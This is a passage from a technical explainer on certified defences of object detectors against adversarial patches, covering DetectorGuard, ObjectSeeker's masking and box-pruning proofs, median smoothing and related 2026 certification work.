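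In an image of two dogs, the base detector might find both while the map is active only on the left one. The left dog is a match and the right dog is a benign mismatch, so DetectorGuard returns both boxes. Suppose a patch then makes the base detector miss both dogs, but the map is still active on the left one. No box accounts for that activity, so DetectorGuard raises an alert.

After clearing the cells inside the base detector's boxes, the explainer runs DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, on the remaining active cells. DBSCAN groups densely packed points and treats isolated points as outliers. With the default settings, a cluster needs at least one cell with 24 or more active cells within a distance of 3, counting the cell itself. Only 29 cells on a square grid lie that close, so the active cells must nearly fill a disc seven cells across. A strip of active cells four cells wide cannot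 trigger an alert, however long it is, because at most 22 of its cells fall inside any such disc.

An attack on the classifier could cause a benign mismatch, but DetectorGuard ignores that possibility. This is safe against hiding attacks because the base detector has still found the object. To hide an object, the attacker has to both remove its box and break up its cluster of active cells.

### How the design handles the classifier's mistakes

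Even on clean images, a certified classifier can confuse two object classes, mistake background for an object, or mistake an object for background. DetectorGuard handles each error differently.

Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike does no direct harm, because the map does not record classes. Xiang and Mittal regard this error as fully eliminated, but a small effect may remain because the predictor adds up the scores for each class separately before it takes the maximum. If half of the windows on a bicycle score highest for "motorbike", the evidence is split between the two classes, and some cells may fall below the threshold. The bicycle could then be missing from the map, just as if the classifier had labelled it background.

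The classifier's most harmful error on clean images is mistaking background for an object, because this can cause a false alert. The threshold removes false activity with low scores, and the clustering step removes activity in scattered cells. High-scoring false activity in a compact area still triggers an alert, and the user loses every box in the image. DetectorGuard also raises a false alert if the base detector misses a real object on a clean image and the classifier's map correctly shows it.

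Mistaking an object for background has no effect on clean images because it causes a benign mismatch, in which case DetectorGuard keeps the base detector's box.

This asymmetry allows a designer to use a weak classifier. Building a classifier that rarely misses objects and also rarely detects objects that aren't there is hard, but achieving one of the two is easy. Raising $\theta$ removes false activity but causes more misses, which DetectorGuard tolerates. In the extreme case, the predictor always returns an empty map, and DetectorGuard behaves exactly like its base detector. It then raises no false alerts and loses no average precision, but it cannot certify any object.

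Xiang and Mittal describe their robustness as "free" because average precision on clean images falls by less than one percentage point. The weak classifier still reduces the number of certificates. An object missing from the clean map has no cluster that could survive an attack, so it cannot be certified even if the base detector finds it every time. Xiang and Mittal expect better robust classifiers to increase the number of certified objects without any other change to the design.

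### Certifying one object

For each object, the certifier works through these steps:

1. Run DetectorGuard on the clean image. If the output has no correct box for the object, refuse the certificate.
2. Compute the clipped local logits for the whole image.
3. Take one allowed patch location and set the logits to zero in every cell whose 33-pixel square touches the patch.
4. Rebuild the objectness map from the remaining logits, using the same windows and threshold as before.
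5. Cut out the part of the map inside the object's box and run DBSCAN on it. If it finds no cluster, refuse the certificate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other allowed location. If a cluster survives each time, grant the certificate.

The certifier does not need to search over the contents of the patch. It sets the logits to zero, which covers all possible contents because clipping prevents any value that would be worse for the object.

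The number of locations to check is also manageable. A 32×32-pixel patch has about 148,000 possible positions in a 416×416 image, but positions that affect the same cells need only one check, which leaves about 1,600 cases. The same procedure can certify against several patches by setting more cells to zero. Two patches already give 1.4 million cases per image, so Xiang and Mittal tested multiple patches on only 50 images and a sixteenth of the combinations.

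### Why the certificate holds

Suppose the certifier has granted a certificate, and an attacker places a patch with any content at one of the allowed locations. Let $A$ be the set of cells whose squares touch the patch. Outside $A$, the local logits are the same as on the clean image. Inside $A$, they are at least zero because of clipping. The score $S'_k(c)$ of each cell on the attacked image therefore satisfies

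$$S'_k(c)\ \ge\ \sum_{W \ni c}\ \sum_{\substack{u \in W \\ u \notin A}} v_k(u).$$

The right-hand side is the score the certifier computed in step 4. Every cell active in the certifier's worst-case map is therefore also active in the map of the attacked image. The attacker may activate more cells, but these can only enlarge a cluster, so the cluster the certifier found inside the object's box must still be there.

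This completes the proof, since the cluster triggers an alert unless at least one of the base detector's boxes overlaps the object.

The proof checks whether boxes overlap on the grid of cells, not in the image itself. Xiang and Mittal assign to each box all the cells whose 33-pixel squares touch it, so two boxes 20 pixels apart in the image can share cells. Taken literally, this means that a false box just beside a pedestrian could clear some of the pedestrian's cells, and a small object with false boxes on several sides might lose its cluster even though no box touches it. The certifier could avoid this by counting only cells whose squares lie well inside the object, but it would then certify fewer objects.

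Xiang and Mittal also tried another way of combining the logits, robust masking from *PatchGuard*. For each class, it removes the group of neighbouring cells with the most evidence, on the theory that a patch must create unusually large values to make a wrong class win. The removed cells often contain genuine evidence. In the worst case, the true class loses both the cells under the patch and a second group, so the guaranteed score is lower than with clipping. DetectorGuard certified fewer objects with robust masking on all three datasets. This makes sense because robust masking protects against inflated evidence, which cannot hide an object from DetectorGuard.

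### Counting the cells that a patch corrupts

How much evidence the attacker can erase depends on the number of cells in $A$. Along one axis, the patch is $p = 32$ pixels wide, each square is $r = 33$ pixels wide, and neighbouring squares start $s = 8$ pixels apart. The square of cell $i$ covers pixels $8i$ to $8i + 32$, and a patch that starts at pixel $a$ covers pixels $a$ to $a + 31$. The two overlap when

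$$a - 32 \ \le\ 8i\ \le\ a + 31.$$

This range contains 64 consecutive integers, and 8 of them are multiples of 8, which matches the formula for classifiers, $\lceil (p + r - 1)/s \rceil$.

The patch therefore corrupts a block of 8 by 8 cells wherever it is placed, unless it is close to the border of the image.

The count is conservative. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues point out that a feature depends mostly on the centre of its square, so a patch that touches only the edge has little effect on the feature. The certifier still sets that cell to zero, because a small effect is hard to bound.

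*PatchGuard* measures how the width of the squares affects accuracy for classifiers on CIFAR-10, with images enlarged to 192 by 192 pixels and a patch 48 pixels wide. The corrupted share in the table follows from the formula above:

| Network | Width of square | Corrupted share of features | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 25% | 87.9% | 20.6% |
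| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 13% | 83.3% | 26.8% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 9% | 75.0% | 37.5% |

DetectorGuard uses the widest of these squares, which favours accuracy on clean images.

### Why the position of the patch matters

A patch affects more of the map than the cells it corrupts, because each window spreads evidence over 8 cells in each direction. A window can contain both a corrupted cell and an object cell only if they are at most 7 cells apart along both axes. If the corrupted cells are at least 8 cells from the object along either axis, the patch cannot change the object's part of the map. This matches the distance at which Xiang and Mittal begin to call a patch far, and it fits their finding that a second patch made no difference to certified recall against far-patches.

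A far-patch certificate therefore requires only that the base detector find the object on the clean image and that the clean map contain a cluster inside the object's box. Yet Xiang and colleagues report that only about 30% of objects pass for VOC and 10% for COCO. The rates are about as low even with the perfect clean detector, so the classifier must be the cause. For most objects, the map has no adequate cluster even before an attack.

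A patch on the object also erases evidence the classifier did find. The corrupted block is the same size as the default window, 8 by 8 cells, so the window that lines up with the block keeps no evidence. A window shifted one cell to the side keeps 8 of its 64 cells, and one shifted four cells sideways and four down keeps 48. A cell in the middle of the block draws on all of these windows. If the object is large and its evidence is evenly spread, this cell keeps about 44% of its clean score, so it stays active only if that score was at least 2.3 times the threshold.

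Smaller objects lose more. If an object is 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high, with the patch in its centre, three quarters of it remain visible, which is usually enough for a person to recognise it. But the visible part is a frame only 16 pixels wide, and the classifier's squares are 33 pixels wide, so any square that avoids the patch extends beyond the object and is more than half background. The object touches 12 by 12 cells, and the patch corrupts the central 64. Even if all 144 cells had provided equal evidence, a cell in the middle would keep only 36% of its score. In practice it would probably keep less, since the remaining cells contain mostly background.

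At the image sizes Xiang and Mittal use, more than a third of the objects in VOC, about two thirds of those in COCO and about three quarters of those in KITTI are smaller than a 64-pixel square. If an object is no larger than the patch, the attacker can cover it completely, so every square that touches the object also touches the patch. The certifier sets the cells for those squares to zero, and the worst-case map then contains no evidence from the object.

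## Building a detector that recovers hidden objects: ObjectSeeker

DetectorGuard's robust classifier limits how many objects it can certify. More accurate robust classifiers have appeared since, but Xiang and colleagues consider them too slow for DetectorGuard's sliding windows. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, runs an ordinary detector many times on the same image, each time with a different part blanked out, and merges the results without using a robust classifier. If one of the masks covers the whole patch but leaves part of a pedestrian visible, the detector can still find the pedestrian.

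The detector needs no special training for this. Ordinary training photographs contain many objects partly hidden behind others, so detectors already learn to recognise an object from part of it.

### Blanking out one side of the image

The masking defences for classifiers slide a mask across the image, and the mask must be at least as large as the patch. If the mask is 50 pixels wide and the patch is 60, no position of the mask covers the patch, and the proof fails for every image. *MRCert* has the same dependence, because it requires a mask set to contain, for each patch in a stated set, a mask that encloses it. The designer therefore has to decide on the threat model before building the defence.

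ObjectSeeker's masks depend only on the size of the image and on a number $k$. The defence draws $k$ evenly spaced vertical lines at

$$x_t = t \left\lceil \frac{W}{k+1} \right\rceil, \qquad t = 1, \dots, k,$$

and $k$ horizontal lines in the same way. For each vertical line it makes one mask that blanks everything to the left and another that blanks everything to the right. For each horizontal line it blanks everything above and then everything below. This gives $4k$ masked images. Xiang and colleagues call the blanked parts "image halves", although a line near the edge of the image divides it very unevenly.

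In an image of 620 by 620 pixels, the default $k = 30$ places the lines 20 pixels apart, at 20, 40 and so on up to 600. An object fills the square from 200 to 400 along both axes, and the attacker puts a patch 50 pixels wide at its centre, from 275 to 325. The vertical lines at 280, 300 and 320 cut through the patch, but the line at 260 passes to its left. When the defence blanks everything to the right of that line, the patch disappears and a strip of the object 60 pixels wide and 200 pixels high stays visible. Blanking everything to the left of the line at 340 keeps a strip of the same size on the object's right side, and two horizontal lines do the same for the top and bottom.

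This argument doesn't depend on the patch's size or shape. If a line misses the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of the line, and blanking that side removes it. The defence blanks each side of every line in turn, so there is no need to know which lines miss the patch. In the example, 54 of the 120 masked images are free of the patch. The other 66 still show at least part of it, and the attacker may control what the detector returns on those.

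Together, the patch-free images show everything outside a square 80 pixels wide, which is enclosed by the four lines closest to the patch and covers 1.7% of the image. But each of them shows only one side of the patch, so the detector never receives the whole area around the patch at once, as a person looking at the attacked object would. A mask fitted closely to the patch would leave that whole area visible, but the designer would have to know the patch's size to make one.

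The masks can remove a patch only if at least one line misses it, although Xiang and colleagues describe them as suitable for a patch of any shape, size and location. A thin L-shaped patch along the left and bottom edges of the image crosses every vertical and horizontal line, as does a thin diagonal strip from corner to corner. No mask removes either, even if the patch covers very few pixels. The method would also work with diagonal or curved lines, which could deal with some of these shapes, but Xiang and colleagues chose vertical and horizontal ones because detectors draw boxes with vertical and horizontal sides. They also assume a single patch, because with two patches in opposite corners, no mask would remove both.

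### Why certification still needs a threat model

Inference uses no information about the patch, but the certifier needs the set $\mathcal{R}$ of allowed patch regions because the patch determines how much of the object remains visible. Suppose the patch in the example grows to 190 pixels and spans 205 to 395. The nearest lines that don't cross it are at 200 and 400, on the edges of the object, so the patch-free images show none of the object and the certificate fails.

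A certificate against one patch also holds for any patch that fits inside it, because a mask that covers the larger patch covers the smaller one too. For example, an object certified against a 50-pixel square at every position is also safe against a disc, a star or a strip of text that fits inside such a square. An engineer who is unsure what patch an attacker will use can therefore certify against a large square instead of certifying each smaller shape separately.

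Patch-agnostic masks have an advantage when the engineer underestimates the patch size. If a patch is larger than the sliding mask, the classifier defence may have no clean view of the image. ObjectSeeker will normally still have clean views and may find the object in them. The published certified recall no longer applies to the larger patch, but the engineer can rerun the certifier with a new $\mathcal{R}$ without changing the deployed system.

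### Why ordinary duplicate removal is unsafe

Masking produces far more boxes than there are objects. In the example without a patch, 42 of the 120 masked images show the whole object, 36 show part of it and 42 show none of it. The detector could therefore return up to 78 masked boxes for one object, in addition to the base box from the full image. ObjectSeeker has to remove the extra boxes, or nearly all of them would count as false positives.

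Detectors usually remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process on the boxes that remain. This works when duplicates are similar in position and size. But a box around the left part of a motorbike can have a low IoU with a box around the whole motorbike, so both may be kept.

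Suppose the detector sees the 60-pixel strip on the left of the object and draws its box a little too wide, from 180 to 260. Of the box's 80-pixel width, 60 pixels are on the object and 20 are beside it. Its IoU with a correct box around the whole object is 0.27. Non-maximum suppression would need a threshold below 0.27, such as 0.2, to treat the partial box as a duplicate on clean images.

An attacker can exploit such a low threshold. Suppose the patch removes the base box on the object and makes the detector return a high-confidence box on the narrow area beside the object, from 180 to 200. This false box covers a quarter of the good partial box, so their IoU is 0.25. Non-maximum suppression deletes the good box as a duplicate and keeps the false one, which does not touch the object. If the attacker does the same to the other partial boxes, the object is hidden, even though the detector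 found it in several masked images.

ObjectSeeker measures similarity differently. It computes the share of the masked box $b_m$ that a base box $b_b$ covers,

$$\text{IoA}(b_m, b_b) = \frac{|b_m \cap b_b|}{|b_m|},$$

and deletes the masked box only if this share exceeds the filtering threshold $\tau$, which is 0.6 by default. The order of the two boxes matters here. A correct base box around the whole object covers 75% of the partial box, so ObjectSeeker deletes the partial box as a duplicate. The attacker's narrow box covers 25% of it, so the partial box stays.

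### Box pruning step by step

The complete inference procedure has six steps:

1. Run the detector on the full image and keep every box whose confidence exceeds the threshold $\gamma_b$. These are the base boxes.
2. Run the detector on each of the $4k$ masked images and keep every box whose confidence exceeds a second threshold, $\gamma_m$. These are the masked boxes.
3. Delete each masked box if a single base box with the same label covers more than $\tau$ of it.
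4. Group the remaining masked boxes that are similar to each other.
5. Replace each group with one box that contains all its members.
6. Return these group boxes together with all the base boxes.

Xiang and colleagues set $\gamma_m$ higher than $\gamma_b$ because detectors are less precise when they see only part of an object. Their rule is

$$\gamma_m = \max\bigl(\alpha,\ \gamma_b + (1 - \gamma_b)\,\beta\bigr),$$

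with $\alpha = \beta = 0.8$ for the detector YOLOR on PASCAL VOC. If the operator sets $\gamma_b$ to 0.5, masked boxes need a confidence above 0.9. This affects certification too, since a strip that the detector recognises with a confidence of only 0.85 produces no masked box and cannot support a certificate.

On a clean image, the base boxes usually account for nearly all the masked boxes, so step 3 deletes those masked boxes and the output is close to the undefended detector's. When a hiding attack removes the base box, step 3 keeps the masked boxes from the patch-free images.

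The grouping step uses DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that DetectorGuard applies to its map. The distance between two boxes $a$ and $b$ is

$$1 - \max\bigl(\text{IoA}(a, b),\ \text{IoA}(b, a)\bigr),$$

and DBSCAN links boxes that are closer than 0.1, meaning that one box covers more than 90% of the other. Links can form a chain, so two boxes may end up in the same group without resembling each other. Unlike DetectorGuard, which discards isolated cells, ObjectSeeker must keep isolated boxes, because the only good box for an object may be one of them. Xiang and colleagues therefore allow a group to consist of a single box. They note that the clustering settings have no effect on the guarantee, which is true as long as step 4 never discards a box.

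ObjectSeeker can return several partial boxes for one object. In the running example, suppose that the detector draws its boxes exactly around the visible parts of the object and that the attacker adds none. The largest masked boxes are then the strips on the left, right, top and bottom, each 60 pixels wide and 200 pixels long. Narrower strips from other masks lie inside these and join their groups. The left and top strips share only 30% of their area, so DBSCAN does not link them, and ObjectSeeker returns four boxes around the object's edges. Each has an IoU of 0.3 with the true box, so by the usual rule all four would be false positives and the object would count as missed. Under the IoA definition at $T = 0$, any one of them is enough. Real detectors often guess how far an object extends behind a mask, which may improve the output.

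### How much of the object must survive

The attacker may control every base box and the masked boxes from images that still show the patch. The proof must therefore show that a good masked box from a patch-free image leads to a good box in the output, regardless of the other boxes. Xiang and colleagues call a masked box with this property pruning-safe.

The danger comes from step 3, where a base box can delete the good masked box. Suppose a base box $b_b$ does this. It must then cover more than $\tau$ of the masked box:

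$$|b_m \cap b_b| > \tau\,|b_m|.$$

The attacker would like this shared area to lie outside the object. But only part of the masked box lies outside the object, and that part has area $|b_m \setminus b_{\text{gt}}|$. Even if the base box covers all of it, the rest of the shared area must lie on the object:

$$|b_{\text{gt}} \cap b_b|\ >\ \tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{\text{gt}}|.$$

Dividing by the area of the object gives a lower bound on the overlap between the object and any base box that can delete $b_m$:

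$$\text{IoA}(b_{\text{gt}}, b_b)\ >\ L = \frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{\text{gt}}|}{|b_{\text{gt}}|}.$$

If $L > T$, the masked box is pruning-safe. When step 3 deletes the masked box, the base box responsible overlaps the object by more than $L$, and step 6 returns every base box. When step 3 keeps the masked box, its own overlap with the object is at least $L$, because

$$\text{IoA}(b_{\text{gt}}, b_m) = \frac{|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{\text{gt}}|}{|b_{\text{gt}}|}\ \ge\ L.$$

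Steps 4 and 5 then place the masked box inside a group box, so the overlap with the object cannot shrink. In both cases the output contains a box whose IoA with the object exceeds $T$. The argument also depends on the rule that only base boxes can delete masked boxes and nothing can delete a base box. Otherwise an attacker could use a second box to delete the good box and a third to delete the second, reducing the overlap each time.

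The bound is easier to read when the area of the masked box is split into the part on the object, $B$, and the part outside, $C$:

$$L = \frac{\tau B - (1 - \tau)\,C}{|b_{\text{gt}}|}.$$

With $\tau = 0.6$, each pixel on the object adds 0.6 to the numerator and each pixel outside it subtracts 0.4. $L$ is positive only if more than 40% of the masked box lies on the object. For the 200-by-200 object in the example:

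| Masked box | Area on the object | Area outside | $L$ | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the true box | 40,000 | 0 | 0.60 | pass | pass |
| The left half of the object | 20,000 | 0 | 0.30 | pass | pass |
| A strip 60 pixels wide inside the object | 12,000 | 0 | 0.18 | pass | fail |
| The same strip, extended 20 pixels beyond the object | 12,000 | 4,000 | 0.14 | pass | fail |
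| The same strip, extended 100 pixels beyond the object | 12,000 | 20,000 | −0.02 | fail | fail |

In the last row, a base box on the 100 pixels beside the object would cover 62.5% of the masked box, so the masked box would be deleted even though the base box does not touch the object.

The strip inside the object fails at $T = 0.2$ even though it covers 30% of the object. This failure reflects a possible attack, not just an overly cautious proof. An attacker who fully controls the base boxes could place one on the leftmost 37 pixels of the object. That box would cover only 18.5% of the object but 62% of the strip, so step 3 would delete the strip. Three similar boxes could delete the strips on the other sides, and no box in the output would then cover more than 20% of the object. Few real patches are likely to give an attacker such fine control, but the certificate has to hold even for those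 that do.

The first row shows the highest value that $L$ can reach. Since $B$ cannot exceed the area of the object, $L$ cannot exceed $\tau$, and it equals $\tau$ only when the masked box matches the true box exactly. With the default setting, ObjectSeeker therefore cannot certify any object at $T = 0.6$ or above, however small or distant the patch. A robot that requires $T = 0.8$ to steer around obstacles needs $\tau$ above 0.8. Raising $\tau$ this far means the filter detects fewer duplicates, which lowers precision on clean images.

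The ceiling also applies to better detectors, because it comes from the filter. At $\tau = 0.6$, even a perfect detector would get no certificates at $T = 0.6$.

### Checking every allowed location

To certify an object, the certifier checks each allowed patch region $r$ in turn. A mask $m$ covers $r$ if $m \le r$ at every pixel, where 0 marks the blanked pixels in $m$ and the patch pixels in $r$. The certifier runs the detector on the clean image with each mask that covers $r$ and looks for a masked box with $L > T$. The object is certified only if every region has at least one such box.

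A mask that covers the patch removes the attacker's pixels, so the masked box that the certifier found must also appear under attack. This holds whatever the detector returns on the other masked images.

The patch at the centre is the hardest for the object in the example. If the attacker moves it five pixels to the left, to span 270 to 320, the line at 320 no longer cuts through it, and the visible strip on the right grows from 60 to 80 pixels. Any other position of the 50-pixel patch leaves a strip at least 60 pixels wide on one side. If the detector returns an accurate and confident box for each of these strips, the object passes at $T = 0$ for every location. If the detector misses the strips for even one location, perhaps because every visible part of a dog is plain brown fur, the object has no certificate against patches that may sit on it. It can still have a certificate against far-patches,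 since the certifier checks each threat model separately.

The defence fails more easily on small objects. If an object is 60 pixels wide, from 280 to 340, a 50-pixel patch in the middle leaves a 5-pixel border on each side. The nearest lines that miss the patch are at 280 and 340, so the masks blank the border as well. More closely spaced lines would expose the border, but few detectors could recognise an object from such a narrow strip.

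The certifier needs only $4k$ detector runs per image, because it can reuse the masked results for every patch location and every object. A 50-pixel patch has about 326,000 possible locations in the 620-pixel image, but locations that fall between the same lines have the same masks available, so the certifier has to check only about 3,200 cases.

This requirement is weaker than that of *Minority Reports* because ObjectSeeker needs only one good masked box for each patch location, not a correct result from every mask. Since a detector outputs a list of boxes rather than the single label a classifier outputs, ObjectSeeker can add the box from the patch-free image without checking whether the other boxes are genuine.

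### A variant that certifies IoU

An IoA certificate allows boxes of any size. To certify IoU, ObjectSeeker needs a filter that an attacker cannot exploit with an oversized base box. Xiang and colleagues do this for far-patches by splitting the masked boxes into two groups based on distance from the mask.

A masked box belongs to the distant group if its gap to the mask is larger than 5% of the image's width or height, depending on the direction (31 pixels in the 620-pixel image). Masks that far away barely change the boxes, so the variant can recognise duplicates by IoU. It deletes a distant masked box if its IoU with a base box exceeds 0.8, then applies non-maximum suppression with the same threshold to the remaining distant boxes. Non-maximum suppression is safe here because it deletes a box only if another box nearly matches it.

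The remaining masked boxes touch or lie close to the mask and may show only part of an object. The variant filters and merges them with IoA, as before. These boxes can support an IoA certificate but not an IoU one.

The 5% rule fits the definition of a far-patch, which requires a gap of more than 10%. Suppose a patch lies more than 62 pixels to the left of the object. The nearest line that misses the patch is at most 19 pixels beyond its right edge, so the mask ends more than 40 pixels from the object. An accurate masked box therefore falls in the distant group.

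The bound uses three areas. Let $A$ be the part of the object outside the masked box, $B$ the part they share, and $C$ the part of the masked box outside the object. To do the most damage, the attacker wants a box $b_b$ that has an IoU above $\tau$ with the masked box, so that it can delete it, but as little IoU as possible with the object. The best choice covers all of $C$, since this brings it closer to the masked box without touching the object. It covers none of $A$, which would only increase its overlap with the object. Let $a$ be the area it covers within $B$. If it covers nothing else, the condition for deletion is

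$$\frac{C + a}{B + C} > \tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a > \tau B - (1 - \tau)\,C.$$

The attacker could extend the box into the background, but the box would then need to cover more of $B$ to stay above the threshold, and its IoU with the object would not fall. The object and the attacker's box together cover $A + B + C$, so whenever the bound is positive,

$$\text{IoU}(b_{\text{gt}}, b_b)\ >\ L_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{\tau B - (1 - \tau)\,C}{A + B + C}.$$

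The numerator is the same as in the IoA bound, but the denominator now includes $C$, so a masked box that extends beyond the object lowers the bound twice.

The proof is similar to the earlier one. If a base box deletes the good masked box, that base box satisfies the bound and reaches the output. If non-maximum suppression deletes it, the more confident box that replaces it does the same. If nothing deletes it, the masked box itself reaches the output, and its IoU with the object is at least the bound.

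Suppose the masked box for the 200-by-200 object has the right size but lies 10 pixels too far to the right. Then $A$ and $C$ are each 2,000 pixels and $B$ is 38,000, so with $\tau = 0.8$

$$L_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{0.8 \times 38{,}000 - 0.2 \times 2{,}000}{42{,}000} = 0.71.$$

This passes at $T = 0.5$, the level that Xiang and colleagues use. If the box is 30 pixels too far to the right, the bound is 0.57 and the object still passes. At 40 pixels the bound is exactly 0.5, and the object fails certification. The masked box still has an IoU of 0.67, well above the usual cut-off for a correct detection, but the proof must allow for a different box replacing it.

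A base box over the whole image can no longer delete a correct 200-by-200 masked box, because their IoU is only 0.10. The output therefore still contains an accurate box for the object, along with the false box.

The method fails when the patch is on the object because a mask that covers the patch also hides part of the object. In the running example, the best strip has an IoU of 0.3 with the true box, which is below 0.5 even without an attack. A detector could do better only by correctly guessing the object's hidden extent, but its box would then touch or extend under the mask and fall in the other group.

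Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. On a clean image, the strip duplicates the base box around the whole object, and their IoU is also 0.3. The filter would need $\tau$ below 0.3 to delete the strip by IoU. But $L_{\text{IoU}}$, like $L$, can never exceed $\tau$, so it could not reach 0.5 for any object. With a high $\tau$, partial boxes would remain in the output on every clean image.

With a close-patch, the whole object may remain visible beside the mask, and the detector may draw a perfect box around it. But the defence doesn't have the true box during inference. When a box ends at the edge of a mask, the defence can't determine from the box alone whether it encloses a complete pedestrian or the front third of a bus, so it has to treat every box near the mask as possibly partial.

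## Choosing among other certificates for detectors and for patches

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker certify against an attacker who may change one region of an image arbitrarily. Most other work on certified detectors assumes an attacker who may change every pixel, but only slightly. Papers of both kinds call their detectors "certified" or "verified", so an engineer worried about printed patches has to check which changes a proof covers.

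Researchers often measure a spread-out change by its L2 norm. If $\delta$ lists the change to every colour value in the image, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

A certificate with radius $\epsilon$ covers every change whose norm is below $\epsilon$, wherever in the image it falls.

### Taking the median of many noisy detections

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certificate of this kind for detectors. Its method, median smoothing, adds different random noise to each of 2,000 copies of the image, runs an ordinary detector on all of them and takes the median of the results. The method treats detection as regression, meaning that the model outputs numbers, such as the position of a box's left edge, instead of choosing a label.

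Earlier smoothing methods for classifiers used the mean, which gives weak guarantees for box coordinates. Suppose an image is 416 pixels wide and the left edge of a box lies at pixel 208 on average across noisy copies of the image. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of $\epsilon = 0.36$, the mean certificate guarantees only that the edge stays between pixels 31 and 385. The bound is this loose even if the edge varies by at most a pixel across the copies, because it depends on the range of possible values and not on how closely the values cluster.

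The median certificate uses the clustering. Let $h_p(x)$ be the $p$-th percentile of a coordinate over noisy copies of image $x$. For every change $\delta$ with a norm below $\epsilon$,

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x)\ \le\ h_p(x+\delta)\ \le\ h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

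where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the median, $p$ is 50%. The ratio $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 1.44, so the two limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

Suppose the box's left edge is at pixel 210 or further left in 92.5% of the noisy copies of the clean image. The attack shifts the centre of the noise by at most 0.36, which can reduce this share to no lower than 50%. The median edge on the attacked image therefore can't lie to the right of pixel 210. Since 2,000 samples only estimate the percentiles, the certifier adds a safety margin by using roughly the 100th and 1,900th sorted values. Each bound then holds with 99.999% confidence.

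These limits give a range for each of the four coordinates. The certifier computes the IoU with the true box for all 16 combinations of extreme values and accepts the detection if the lowest IoU exceeds 0.5. It treats the class label as a fifth number, whose upper and lower limits must be equal.

The median only makes sense if the same position in the list refers to the same object in every noisy copy. If the detector finds an extra dog in some copies, every later box moves down one place, and the median mixes coordinates of different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting boxes by location and by dividing them into separate bins for each class and each cell of a 3-by-3 grid. They also run a denoiser before the detector. Their results for YOLOv3 on MS COCO show how much these steps matter:

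| Setup | Clean AP0.5 | Certified AP0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 without smoothing | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothing, no bins, sorted by objectness score | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| Smoothing, bins for class and location, sorted by location | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

More accurate detectors did not improve certified AP0.5. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN started with a higher AP0.5 than YOLOv3 but reached only 1.7% and 1.5% certified AP0.5. Certified AP0.5 is a lower bound and probably a loose one, since an attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced recall by only 1.1%.

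Certified AP also accounts for boxes that an attacker invents, which DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker leave out. Chiang and colleagues calculate certified precision by dividing the number of certified boxes by the largest number of boxes that the detector could output under attack, so invented boxes lower the score. This is one reason not to compare the 4.2% with the 37.8% of MS COCO objects that Xiang and colleagues certified against far-patches, using the IoU variant of ObjectSeeker with the detector YOLOR. The 37.8% is also a recall, at a clean recall of 60%, and applies to a different attacker.

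### Why a patch falls outside the radius

A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If the attacker changes each of them from 0 to 1, the norm of the change is

$$\sqrt{32 \times 32 \times 3} \approx 55.4,$$

which is 154 times the certified radius of 0.36. The norm is smaller when the original pixels are less extreme, but changing every value from mid-grey to black or white still gives 27.7. Even a single colour value in a single pixel is enough to leave the certified range, because changing it from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1.

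An attacker who stayed within the radius and spread the change evenly over the patch could alter each value by only 0.0065, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. A change that small doesn't require a printed patch, and no printer or camera could reproduce it reliably.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because keeping the same percentiles at a radius of 55.4 would require noise with a standard deviation of 38.5, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Chiang and colleagues leave patches to future work and suggest building on a method by Levine and Feizi, which classifies an image from many small visible pieces, so that a patch can reach only a limited number of them. If it reached 10 pieces out of 100, it could move the median by at most 10 places in the sorted list. But each piece would have to show enough of a car to locate the whole car,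 and a narrow strip of an image rarely does.

A patch certificate doesn't imply an L2 certificate. ObjectSeeker's proof needs a mask that removes everything the attacker changed, but an L2 attack can change the whole image faintly, and a mask that removed such a change would have to cover the whole image. An engineer concerned about both kinds of attack needs a separate guarantee for each.

### Three approaches from 2026

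Recent work on robust detectors has mostly continued to study changes spread across the image. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) gives strict proofs of properties of small detectors, while *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives statistical guarantees for large ones. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to be less sensitive to its input, but does not certify it.

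| Work | Changes considered | Scale | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brückner and colleagues | Brightness, contrast, motion blur | SSD and small YOLO models, one object per image, 50 images per test | No change in the stated range makes the detection fail |
| Liu and colleagues | Random changes of radius 1/255 or 2/255 | Medium and large YOLO models, 100 images with over 520 objects | With 98% confidence, at most 2% of random changes hide the object |
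| Lébé and colleagues | L2 changes computed by six attacks | SSD on thousands of images | Higher accuracy under the attacks tried |

Formal verification, the method of Brückner and colleagues, analyses all the permitted images at once. The verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and computes a range for each layer's output, ending with limits on the position, size and confidence of each box. It then selects every box that could have the highest confidence and checks whether all of them have the right class and enough IoU with the true box. If the ranges are too wide to settle this, it splits the problem into smaller cases and analyses each one.

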